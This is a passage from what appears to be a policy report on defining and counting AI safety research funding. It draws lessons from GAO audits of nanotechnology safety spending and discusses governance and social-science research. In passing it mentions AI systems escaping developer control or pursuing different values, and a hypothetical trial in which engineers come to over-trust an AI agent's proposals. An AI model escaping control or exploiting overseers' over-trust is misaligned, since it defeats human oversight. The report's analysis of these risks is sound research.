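One of the two causes GAO named was the change of categories. Until fiscal year 2004, the initiative sorted its research into nine "grand challenges", one of which was using nanotechnology to improve the environment. The new scheme dropped that heading, but many projects under it were still running. Programme managers told the auditors that they had put these projects under safety because no other category was a closer fit.

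The other cause was that the White House budget office told agencies not to report any dollar twice, but did not tell them whether or how to split one award between categories. NSF ran 16 large nanotechnology centres, many of which did some safety research alongside much other work, and it assigned part of their funding to the safety category. None of the other four agencies divided a project this way. The budget office's analysts also checked only the totals for each category, so they could not have noticed a water filter listed under safety.

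Removing the 22 misfiled projects, worth $6.5 million, lowers the safety share from 2.8 to 2.3 per cent. Whether education and ELSI count makes a much bigger difference, because that category was worth more than five times as much.

### Safety work that the total missed

The official total also left out some research on risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no research budget for nanotechnology, so it paid for 15 projects out of its operating funds between 2004 and 2007. One examined whether the titanium dioxide particles in some sunscreens can pass through the skin. That was safety research, but the total excluded it because the FDA did not count as a research agency.

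The primary-purpose rule excluded other research. To develop ways of delivering drugs with nanoparticles, NIH had to find out how toxic the particles were and whether they built up in the body. NIST was measuring the size, shape and composition of nanomaterials, which is necessary for setting safe exposure limits. Both agencies correctly reported this work elsewhere because its main aim was better medicine or better measurement.

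The $37.7 million total included some money that it shouldn't have, but GAO did not estimate the cost of the research missing from it, so we don't know whether a complete count would have been higher or lower.

### The second audit

In 2008 GAO asked the White House science office to give agencies better guidance, and the office generally agreed with the findings. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) found that no new guidance had appeared by February 2012 and that the safety category still had much the same problems. Of the 236 projects that seven agencies had reported for fiscal year 2010, 43, accounting for $15.5 million, were not clearly directed at risk.

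The table compares the two audits. A dash means that GAO had no reported safety projects to check for that agency and year.

| Agency ($ million) | 2006, reported as safety | 2006, accepted by GAO | 2010, reported as safety | 2010, accepted by GAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 21.1 | 14.7 | 27.1 | 17.1 |
| NIH | 5.6 | 5.6 | 27.7 | 26.4 |
| EPA | 3.6 | 3.6 | 17.6 | 16.9 |
| NIOSH | 4.3 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
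| NIST | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| FDA | – | – | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 37.0 | 30.5 | 91.4 | 76.0 |

Of the 43 doubtful projects, 20 were NSF's, again the most of any agency. Its officials said they reported a project as safety research if it had some relevance to safety, even though the definition required safety to be the main purpose. Some other projects were hard for anyone to classify. A trial of a nanoparticle drug tests both whether the drug works and whether it harms the patient, and regulators weigh the two against each other. A new instrument for detecting nanoparticles could belong under safety or measurement, and agencies differed on which they chose.

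The agencies also had different rules for mixed projects:

- NSF and NIST counted only the part of a project that dealt with safety.
- NIH put each single grant wholly in one category, but could divide a large grant if it contained separate subprojects.
- NIOSH counted all its nanotechnology research as safety, including research on using nanotechnology to protect workers.
- The FDA counted all its regulatory research on nanotechnology, because it thought the category matched its mission.

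One agency could therefore count a project's full cost as safety spending, while another counted part of it and a third counted none. NIH also identified its safety projects with a keyword search. The auditors found that the search had missed a $35,044 subproject because its abstract contained none of the keywords. That sum is tiny, but the search could miss large grants for the same reason.

Even so, the figures were good enough to show a trend. For the five agencies in both audits, reported safety spending rose 2.3-fold between 2006 and 2010. If we use only the projects that GAO accepted, it rose 2.4-fold. The agencies were overcounting by roughly the same proportion in both years, so the error made the level too high without changing the growth much. (The comparison is slightly loose, because in 2012 the auditors set aside projects whose purpose was unclear, and in 2008 only those that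 they judged to have another main purpose.)

Agencies could also report different figures when the budget office changed what it asked for. For a research strategy published in 2011, the office requested data on relevant work even if risk was not the primary purpose. There were then both a narrow and a broad official count of nanotechnology safety research. A reader who compared a figure from one with a figure from the other could have mistaken the difference in definitions for growth.

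The 2012 audit recommended setting targets and timetables for safety research and estimating what the necessary research would cost. GAO later closed both recommendations as not implemented, after an official of the initiative confirmed in June 2016 that no cost estimates existed. The government could therefore say roughly what it spent on safety but not whether that was enough.

### Safety and ethics together again

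The National Science and Technology Council revised its categories for fiscal year 2015, according to its *National Nanotechnology Initiative Strategic Plan* (2014). The return to a combined category probably came with the 2021 strategic plan. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Responsible Development of Nanotechnology*, that plan brought safety and ELSI into one framework called responsible development. Bergeson and Hutton (2022), in *NNI Publishes Supplement to President Biden’s 2022 Budget*, add that education became a separate goal. The budget had a combined category by fiscal year 2024.

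The new category, "responsible development", differs from the old "societal dimensions". The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Program Component Area (PCA) Definitions* includes in it safety research, research on social, economic, ethical and legal questions, and work on research integrity and reproducibility. Education and public engagement now have their own category. Comparing the 2024 figure with the $73.4 million for both parts in 2006 would be misleading because the older sum includes education.

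The latest figures are in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026). Because of rounding, some columns add up to slightly more or less than the totals shown.

| Responsible development ($ million) | 2024, actual | 2025, estimate | 2026, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 19.1 | 19.1 | 8.2 |
| NSF | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3.2 |
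| NIOSH | 10.5 | 8.0 | 0 |
| EPA | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| NIST | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0 |
| FDA | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Other agencies | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 53.9 | 49.1 | 15.5 |

The 2026 budget request would cut funding for responsible development by 68 per cent from the 2025 estimate, compared with 32 per cent for nanotechnology research as a whole. If the request were approved, responsible development's share of the programme would fall from 2.3 to 1.1 per cent.

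This table doesn't give an exact figure for safety research, but the agencies' missions allow a rough estimate. NIOSH, the EPA, the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission exist to protect people or the environment. If we count all their money as safety research, at least $16.6 million of the 2024 total was for safety. The true figure is probably much higher, because the NIH projects that the council describes are mostly toxicology. The whole request for 2026 is $15.5 million, so safety funding would fall even if all of that went to safety and none of the NIH or NSF money did in 2024.

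This estimate judges each project by the agency that funds it, a shortcut GAO criticised in 2012. It also can't show what would happen to ELSI research, which is presumably mostly at NSF and the Department of Agriculture. The department has funded a study of how to win public acceptance for nanotechnology and genetic engineering in food. The study also weighs the risks and benefits of these foods, so it would have been hard to classify even when there were two categories.

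Reported safety funding has also fallen over the longer term. Agencies reported about $90 million for safety alone in 2010. The 2024 figure is about $36 million lower before adjusting for inflation, even though it also includes ethics, law and research integrity.

Safety research has also changed. Much of the work the council now describes concerns particles nobody made on purpose, such as fragments of plastic in food and human tissue, smoke from wildfires, and fumes from 3D printers. Scientists study these particles with instruments and methods developed for engineered nanomaterials. This is a good use of the tools, and microplastics may well matter more to most people than carbon nanotubes. But research on wildfire smoke doesn't make nanotechnology safer, so even a separate safety figure would no longer show how much the government spends on the risks of nanotechnology itself.

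### What carries over to AI

Agencies in the nanotechnology programme reported safety spending separately within the ordinary budget process, although the programme had dozens of members and no central fund. NITRD works in much the same way, and could add a safety category to its AI figures if the White House wanted one.

The auditors' clearest examples of misfiled nanotechnology projects used the technology to protect people from something else. Many AI projects do the same. A model that spots fraudulent bank transfers makes customers safer, but it is an application of AI, whereas a study of how criminals could fool the model is research on the safety of AI. The national AI research plan already mixes these two kinds of work, since its ELSI strategy includes using AI to solve social problems. An official filling in a new "AI safety" line would probably be tempted to include the fraud-detection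 model.

Changing the reporting categories can also distort the funding figures. When the nanotechnology programme dropped its heading for environmental applications, agencies moved those projects into safety. NITRD removed ELSI from its definition of AI research in May 2026. If the same thing happens, agencies with ethics grants still running will report them under the nearest heading, perhaps evaluation and standards, and make that heading look larger than it is. GAO's method of reading each project's description and then questioning the funder would catch such cases, and it would work on AI awards too.

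The boundary is much harder to draw in AI than in nanotechnology. To find out whether carbon nanotubes damage the lungs, a toxicologist exposes animals to them and examines the tissue, while an ethicist needs no laboratory to study whether workers should have the right to refuse to handle nanotubes. Few people would confuse the two projects, and they would rarely compete for the same grant. The auditors could usually tell from an abstract whether a project was about risk.

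In AI, the same project can serve both safety and societal research, as tests for dangerous capabilities do. The danger from a model also depends heavily on what people do with it and who can stop them. The law doesn't affect how toxic a nanoparticle is, though it may affect how many people breathe it in.

Safety research in the nanotechnology programme included risk management as well as toxicology. Of the 97 projects that GAO accepted in 2008, 13 were about managing risk, including good practice in workplaces, and two of those were about communicating it. The official definition covered risk management, so the auditors had no reason to object. Under the same definition, research on what an AI company should do when a model fails a safety test could reasonably count as safety. A study of who should pay when the model causes harm would probably have gone under legal implications, in the societal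 category. The programme therefore offers no single precedent for AI governance research, some of which would have fallen into each category.

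## Should governance research count as AI safety research?

Governance research has a good claim to count as AI safety research when it deals with severe risks from AI, whether a foundation or a government pays for it. But totals for safety funding should list it separately, because readers can't tell from a combined figure how much went to technical research. Two California laws, from 2025 and 2026, show that such research can influence rules, although lawmakers dropped some of the strictest requirements along the way.

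### Safeguards that nobody has to use

The main reason for counting governance research is that a safeguard reduces risk only if developers use it, and some of them will need a law, or at least a good argument, before they do. This reasoning appears throughout *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda by Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Dafoe assumes that making advanced AI safe takes time and money, which companies and countries racing each other will be tempted to save. Institutions can change those incentives, and research can help to design the institutions. He calls the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the worst risks.

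He compares the problem to companies that do harm for profit, such as Volkswagen, which deceived regulators about its cars' emissions. These scandals happen even though such companies employ plenty of sensible people who understand what is going on.

How much governance research adds depends on how much safety costs, and Dafoe sets out the range of views without choosing one. Safeguards might add 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a system, 10 to 100 per cent, or more than 100 per cent. If a system costs $1 billion to develop and the safeguards cost $20 million, most companies would probably pay. If the safeguards cost $500 million, a rival that skipped them would have a large advantage. Even then, some people expect companies to pay, because nobody wants to build an unsafe system, just as nobody wants to build a bridge that falls down. Others expect lawsuits and regulation to force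 companies to pay after the first few accidents, but that would be too late if nobody could recover from the first serious one.

One reply is that the same argument would count research on court budgets and elections, since these also affect whether companies use safeguards, yet nobody calls that research AI safety research. Dafoe doesn't apply the label to his own field, AI governance. He defines AI safety as technical work on how people build AI, and governance as work on the institutions around it, with the same goal of beneficial AI.

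Despite this reply, the argument still holds for some governance research. Road safety research includes the design of seat belts and studies of how to get people to wear them. Those studies count because they are directly about the use of a safeguard, while a study of how voters choose a transport minister is not. The nanotechnology programme similarly put risk management in its safety category. On this reasoning, a study of how to make AI companies act on failed safety tests should count as AI safety research, but a general study of how parliaments work shouldn't.

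Dafoe also describes risks that no change to a model would remove. AI might make an accidental nuclear war more likely even if every system worked as its designers intended, because it could shift the military balance faster than governments could adapt. A funding total limited to technical research would leave out all spending on studying this risk. That exclusion could be defended on the grounds that much of the subject belongs to security studies, but the total should then carry a label such as "technical AI safety", since it omits a risk that AI creates.

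### Governance research that engineers do

Some governance research is technical. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists problems for computer scientists and hardware engineers to solve, with results that would help people make or enforce rules. Anyone who excludes governance research from a total for AI safety funding because lawyers and political scientists do it would have to make an exception for this work.

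One task is to check where a computer chip is. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, but Reuel and colleagues found that smuggling them was easy and that officials could not tell where a chip was after it left the country. Trusted servers could send the chip a message and time its answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away. Several servers in different places could narrow down the location.

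Another task is to check what a developer has used its chips for. Suppose two countries agree to limit the size of AI training runs. During training, a developer could save digital fingerprints of the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the training. A computer cluster that both countries trust could then test whether the recorded training would have produced that model. Alternatively, a sealed part of the chip could sign a statement of which program it ran. That would need very secure software that didn't exist for current chips, and the checks might slow large training runs too much. Reuel and colleagues also warn that governments could use such tools to spy on people who use the chips legitimately.

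However, these researchers write that their field is "not aimed at directly improving the safety of AI systems". For example, a chip that can prove it is in Texas can still run a dangerous model. By this definition, the programmers in the earlier example who write monitoring software for the law faculty are also doing governance research, even though their work is technical.

In practice the two fields overlap. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted papers on what it calls safe AI development, meaning work on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. It left out technical governance, but some of the work it counted is also on Reuel and colleagues' list.

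| Work | Delaney and colleagues | Reuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training models on human feedback | Safety (31 papers) | Outside their field, as direct safety work |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Safety (9 papers) | Technical governance |
| Making a model forget dangerous knowledge | Safety (2 papers) | Technical governance |
| Protecting models from theft | Technical governance, not counted | Technical governance |
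| Checking where chips are | Technical governance, not counted | Technical governance |

The second and third rows cover 11 of the 80 papers, or 14 per cent. Reuel and colleagues include methods for making a model safer only if they also support governance, so the same test could belong to either field depending on why somebody built it. A funder who wants to separate the two fields would have to ask about the purpose of each project, as the auditors of the nanotechnology programme did.

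### A count confined to technical research

Delaney and colleagues left governance out for practical reasons. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists decide which technical research to fund. A funder that doesn't know what the companies are already doing may pay to duplicate it. Delaney's team looked for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and on a server where researchers post papers before publication. They put each paper in the one category that fitted best.

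Research on human feedback made up 39 per cent of the papers, and research on the inner workings of models another 24 per cent. Only one paper created a small example of a misbehaving model to study it, and none dealt specifically with the safety of several AI systems acting together. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to do more of either, so progress might be slow unless someone else funded the work.

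Adding governance papers to this count would have made it less useful. Fifty papers on licensing, for example, would have raised the total from 80 to 130 without changing either gap. Delaney and colleagues excluded governance research because it didn't help with the decision they had in mind. They don't argue that it is unimportant, and they mention technical governance among other "potentially valuable research" that might reduce the risks.

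Funding totals raise the same problem. The 2026 tally of philanthropic grants found $43 million for 2023, of which $24.6 million was for technical research. Someone who took the total for technical spending would overestimate that spending by 75 per cent. The tally missed some grants, but a more complete one would also mislead readers if it gave only the total.

This is a good argument for showing governance separately, but a weaker one for leaving it out, because technical research can also pad the total. Research on human feedback, for example, makes chatbots more helpful to customers as well as safer, so companies would have paid for much of it anyway. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety research and research that makes AI more capable.

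A more basic objection is that governance research doesn't produce methods for making AI systems behave better. Requiring such a method fits the technical definition of safety that both Dafoe and Delaney et al. use, but it would also exclude research that everybody counts, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. These tests show what a model can do without changing it, and people are safer only if somebody then decides to delay the release or add protections. Research on who should make that decision, and on what evidence, is about the next step in the same process.

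*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* is hard to classify. Much of it analyses how reputation, regulation and profit affect what companies study. It produced no safety method and would succeed by changing a funder's decision, so this report's rough test would class it as governance research. It may still have done more for neglected technical problems than another paper on human feedback would have.

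### Advocacy and general policy

Critics can also object that much of what funders call governance is advocacy, though there is little evidence on this. In the 2025 headcount described earlier, advocacy groups employed 16 per cent of the people listed at non-technical organisations, and organisations labelled "research" employed 33 per cent. The rest worked at places such as think tanks and regulators, where some people do research and others brief politicians or enforce laws.

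The objection is strong against counting all governance spending as safety research, but weaker against counting governance research. A campaign to pause AI development isn't research even if it succeeds, and neither is a technical laboratory's recruitment drive, so a careful count of safety research funding would leave out both.

Research is hard to separate from advocacy in organisations that do both. A think tank may pay one person to compare licensing systems, write up the results and then spend a month persuading legislators to adopt the best system. The think tank could report the two activities separately, but funders who give general support have no reason to ask for this.

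Some governance research is also about technology policy in general. Brundage and Bryson's 2016 article, for example, covers patents, minimum wages and computer science lessons because these affect how AI develops. It also recommends a new federal agency to help small businesses, charities and local governments use AI. This is sensible policy work, but most of it has little to do with severe harm. Counting every study of AI policy as safety research would include all of this work.

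### The same research with a different funder

If a foundation's grant for research on AI regulation counts as safety funding, a public grant for the same research should count too. This assumes that the content of research determines whether it is about safety, regardless of who funds it. Anyone compiling funding figures would therefore need a further reason to count one grant and leave out the other.

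The best available defence of the compiler's treating the two funders differently is that they pay for work on different risks. Foundations that fund AI safety mostly want to prevent catastrophes, while a government's ELSI programme also covers discrimination, privacy and jobs. If so, the compiler is not being inconsistent.

Two cases show how far this works. NSF supported Brundage's work on the 2016 article under an award to the Virtual Institute for Responsible Innovation. Dafoe's group published his research agenda in 2018. In the *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe thanks Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust for funding the group. The first two are philanthropic safety funders, and the Leverhulme Trust is a British charity that supports many kinds of research.

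The defence fits most of what the two documents contain. Brundage and Bryson ask who should pay when a driverless car crashes, how to protect people from biased decisions, and how to share the gains from automation. Dafoe limits himself to extreme risks, and lists four sources of them:

- governments that use AI to make totalitarian rule permanent
- wars between great powers
- AI systems more capable than people and with different values
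- competition so fierce that everyone gives up what they care about in order to keep up

He says he chose extreme risks partly because many of his readers prioritize them, and that these risks aren't necessarily the most important.

But the documents also overlap. Brundage and Bryson ask the government to fund research into "means of safely controlling advanced AI systems", and they worry about an arms race in autonomous weapons. Dafoe's agenda has a section on inequality and job losses, and another on public opinion. Dafoe also thanks Brundage, among others, for contributing ideas. A test based on severe risk would therefore include some of the research that NSF supported, and might exclude some that the foundations supported.

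Foundations don't always limit their AI risk categories to work solely on AI. Open Philanthropy listed its grants to Georgetown's CSET in full under risks from advanced AI, although CSET also studies other technologies. A compiler who accepts that listing but rejects an NSF award for being too broad is applying two standards.

The fair solution is to judge every project by whether it deals with severe harm from AI. Someone compiling funding totals could borrow the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines it as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve an AI system helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight,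 or escaping its developer's or user's control.

This definition would include research on chatbots that help people make biological weapons but not research on a biased hiring model. It is probably too narrow for a safety total, because only one of Dafoe's four sources of catastrophe, AI systems with the wrong values, clearly fits. Lasting dictatorship is hardly a single incident, and the legislature excluded lawful activity by the federal government. Someone compiling a total who wanted to include those dangers could keep the idea of a threshold and drop the list of causes.

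The compiler would also have to read about what each project studies, because searching abstracts for "catastrophic risk" would bring back the bias that the common test was meant to remove. Applicants to a foundation have a strong reason to mention catastrophe, while applicants to a research council may leave it out because they weren't asked about it.

### Has governance research changed any rules?

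The argument for counting governance research assumes that such research can affect what companies and governments do. Its record in AI is short but somewhat better than the reputation of the genome programme's ELSI research, and the clearest evidence comes from California.

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models, and asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. Most of its 23 authors work at universities, and one is Anka Reuel, who co-led the paper on technical governance. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group wanted companies to be more open about their risks, cybersecurity and pre-release testing, and wanted legal protection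 for outside experts who test AI models.

Newsom signed SB 53 that September. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The legislature praised the expert group's principles in the law's opening findings, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations".

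That is strong evidence that the report influenced the law, but weaker evidence that the law would have been very different without it. Senator Wiener wrote both bills, and his office describes SB 53 as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties. Legislators had also been working on the subject before the experts met. The report may have mattered most in helping to turn a bill the governor had rejected into one he would sign.

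SB 53 also became weaker before it passed. An earlier version would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The final law only requires them to describe how they use outside assessors. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would also have let the attorney general update the definitions of which models and companies the law covers. Now a state department recommends changes and the legislature decides.

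The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so the state needs to know how much computing each developer has used. Outsiders don't yet have a well-tested way to confirm a company's figure, but Reuel and colleagues' methods could one day let officials do so.

The idea behind a second Californian law has a longer history in research. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments license competing private regulators to oversee AI. The government would decide how safe AI had to be, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of the regulators. Jack Clark then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. A newer version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), argues that governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements, and that leaving the standards to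 industry takes decisions about values away from the public.

Fathom, a non-profit, promoted a version of this idea under the name "independent verification organizations". It sponsored SB 813, a California bill to create them, which Governor Newsom signed in 2026. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, says the law carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's experts. Two lines of research may therefore have led to the same law, which makes it harder to measure the influence of either.

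Credit for the model is also disputed. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces it to Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball, and describes Fathom as building on their work. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* calls Hadfield "a key architect" of regulatory markets. But in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom claims to have developed the model with colleagues there a decade ago, which would predate the 2020 paper. The claim for Hadfield and Clark's published version is better documented, and the research probably shaped the law.

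The idea got from a journal into a bill only with an advocacy group's help, which complicates the objection about advocacy. A compiler can still count the cost of the 2020 paper as research and leave out Fathom's lobbying, but the full cost of changing the rule includes both.

The Californian scheme drops the most demanding part of Clark and Hadfield's proposal, which would have required developers to pay for oversight, and makes participation voluntary. This brings back the problem Dafoe started from, because the developers who most need checking may be the least likely to volunteer. The article in AI Frontiers also expresses doubt that private assessors are the right tool, and suggests requiring developers to buy liability insurance so that insurers would lose their own money if they judged a risk badly.

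A shortage of research may have held up stricter laws. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, found that no state law yet required independent audits of AI, despite several attempts. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of common standards and professional rules for AI auditors, which trade associations had complained about. The associations had reason to stress the difficulties because they were opposing an auditing bill at the time, but setting such standards is a job for governance researchers.

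By July 2026, Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 without waiting for the standards. The bill largely follows SB 53 but requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had supported it, and the governor had signalled that he would sign it. The influence of research is harder to establish here, because the committee's account doesn't connect the audit requirement to any particular study.

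Evidence about laws also doesn't show that anyone is safer. Technical research usually isn't required to show this. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper whether or not any company had used its method, and no funder removes failed experiments from its safety total. If technical grants count because of their aims, governance grants should too. SB 813 doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, and nobody yet knows how many developers will ask for an assessment.

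## Should ethics and social-science research count?

Some ethics and social-science research should count. A study of how people use, trust or supervise an AI system belongs in a safety total if its findings affect the chance of severe harm. Some governance research counts for the same reason. Research on discrimination, job losses and AI's other social harms should have a separate total, because including it would make a figure for severe risks much less useful. Some ethics research falls outside even the broadest definition of safety because it isn't about preventing harm.

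### Harm from a system that works

The case for counting social research starts with the harm an AI system can do even when it works correctly. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, give the example of face recognition that is equally accurate for everyone. An authoritarian government could use it to track down dissidents, and no test of accuracy would reveal that danger.

The people who use a system also affect what it does. Judges who dislike an algorithm's recommendations can ignore or undermine them, so the same software may lead to different decisions in two courtrooms. Institutions also determine who can appeal against a decision and who has to correct a mistake. The "sociotechnical" argument is that harm depends on the software, its users and the institutions around them, so researchers who study only the software will miss part of the hazard.

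Lazar and Nelson (2023) applied it to AI safety in *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial for *Science*. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had been acting head of the White House science office. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, and Lazar and Nelson thought governments were setting research priorities around a technical agenda that could not answer the critical questions.

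Safety engineers in older fields already study a system together with its surroundings, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?*. These engineers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely each failure is, and suggest ways to reduce the risk. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed assessing generative AI in a similar way. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the Weidinger group's list of harms includes false information, leaks of private data, over-reliance on a model, and the energy used to train it. The group argued that this approach could cover both the risks that worry AI ethicists and those that worry AI safety researchers.

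Some safety researchers themselves argue that safety depends on more than technical work. Critch (2024) warns in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that whether technical AI safety research helps humanity depends, as in any technical field, on how people apply its results. Casper writes in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* that safety "is not a model property". He also points out that AI companies have an interest in treating catastrophic risk as a technical problem, because the solutions they say they need could earn them trillions of dollars.

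The argument shows that some hazards can't be detected without social research, but not that all research on AI and society is safety research. How tired nurses are can affect whether a drug harms hospital patients, but that doesn't make all sleep research drug safety research.

### Over-trusting engineers and unpaid illustrators

Both sides could count a study of how operators come to over-trust a system as safety research. Suppose a power company lets an AI agent propose changes to its control software, and an engineer has to approve each one. In a trial on a copy of the system, every proposal is sound for a month. Psychologists then slip in some dangerous changes and count how many the engineers stop. If the engineers catch nine in ten in the first week of dangerous changes but only four in ten by the fifth, the company can't rely on human approval to prevent a blackout.

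Technical safety researchers depend on findings of this kind, even though nobody on that team has to work on the model. One of their proposals for supervising very capable AI is debate, in which one system defends its answer against another's challenges, and a person who couldn't have checked the answer alone decides which side won. Debate works only if people are good at picking the winner. To test such methods, researchers choose a subject in which the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert, and the expert then checks how well the supervisor did. These tests are partly experiments on people, conducted within a technical research programme.

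Suppose economists survey artists whose pictures companies used without permission to train image models, and measure how many commissions the artists lost. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that research on the taking of artists' work clearly counts as AI safety under their definition. A foundation trying to prevent catastrophes would exclude the study, however good it was.

Both studies use social-science methods and concern real harm, but they differ in how severe that harm could be. Someone compiling AI safety funding totals therefore can't decide whether to count a study by checking which department received the grant.

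### The broadest definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from the development or use of AI. They compare this with two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering. The table applies all three definitions to four imagined projects.

| Project | Any harm | Catastrophes only | Safety engineering only |
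|---|---|---|---|
| Whether engineers over-trust an AI agent at a power company | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Whether illustrators lost work to models trained on their pictures | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Whether any highly intelligent agent would have reason to seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether people are owed an explanation as a matter of respect | No | No | No |

They argue that large and small harms often have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such text. They also object that, under a definition limited to future catastrophes, whether research counts can depend on how the researchers describe it. Two teams could run nearly identical experiments on a present-day model, and only the team that said its results would help with future systems would count as doing AI safety. This is a serious concern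 for anyone who compiles a total from grant abstracts.

Their practical argument is weaker. They argue that a research community that ranked projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent would do better than one that ignored some harms from the start. That is almost true by definition, but it is doubtful whether adopting a broad label would produce such a community. A ministry could just as easily relabel whatever its universities were already doing.

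They anticipate the worry that work on catastrophes would lose out, and reply that it would still get priority if it prevented more harm, though they suspect it doesn't. But to choose on merit, a funder needs to know how much money each kind of risk already receives. So even someone who accepts their definition of the field has good reason to want separate funding figures.

Their definition also leaves out some ethics research because it isn't naturally about reducing harm. Examples include research on who may legitimately hold power over others, work that values transparency for its own sake, and work on how AI could improve political representation. They see research on holding companies accountable as mainly about justice for people who have already suffered harm. A compiler who counted all ELSI research as safety would therefore be using a broader definition than these two philosophers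 do.

### What a combined total would hide

Many people in AI safety care mainly about survival. One contributor to the online forum discussion *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This* accepts that description and ranks even the danger of permanent totalitarian rule well below stopping AI from killing everyone. This is one person's view, but several philanthropic safety funders describe their purpose similarly.

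The best argument for a narrow total holds even for people who don't share that priority. Suppose a ministry moves $10 million from tests for dangerous capabilities to studies of AI in classrooms. A total that includes both would stay the same, so someone using it to judge whether protection against severe risks was keeping up with the technology would miss the cut to the tests.

Official language makes the problem worse. According to *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used "safety" so broadly that it seemed to cover civil rights, job disruption, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign developers. A funding total based on that usage could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to each other.

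Some people who study present harms don't want the label either. In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023), policy director at the research institute Data & Society, noted in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that many people applauded, but he was uneasy that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

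AI ethicists often complain that worry about unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Some engineers complain in return that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model. The ethicists' complaint is partly about money, and no one could check it if safety and ethics funding were reported as a single total. Ethicists therefore have as much reason as safety funders to ask for separate figures.

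### What counts of papers can settle

The results of a survey of published research depend heavily on how it searches for papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote *AI Safety for Everyone* to test the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two databases, up to 1 November 2023, for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. After screening all of these papers, they kept 383, about one in seven.

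They sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with problems caused by noise and outliers, such as image classifiers failing on corrupted pictures. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included a few papers on existential risk. In a later essay, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) reports that a very small fraction of the papers explicitly concerned extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk.

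The review shows that peer-reviewed safety research covers much more than extinction. It supports a funding total that includes a broad range of technical work, but it is poor evidence for counting social science. The search had no terms for fairness, bias or ethics, and the screening removed papers whose stated motivation didn't include a need for safe AI *algorithms*, so a survey of illustrators would probably have been left out. The review also excluded online forums and most papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, and a good deal of work on catastrophic risk appears there.

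Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that fixes for today's systems won't work on a superintelligent one. She says that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that the strict rules for aircraft grew out of decades of learning from failures. This fairly describes aviation, where the industry survived each crash and could study the wreckage. Her argument is less reassuring to people who fear that nobody could recover from the first serious failure of an advanced AI. This disagreement explains much of the dispute over what to count.

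In 2020, by contrast, Juric and colleagues treated ethics and policy as two of AI safety's three branches. They searched three databases for work published between 1985 and 2019, adjusting the search terms until about 90 per cent of the results they sampled were relevant. They found that research on AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003, while research on AI policy barely existed before 2018.

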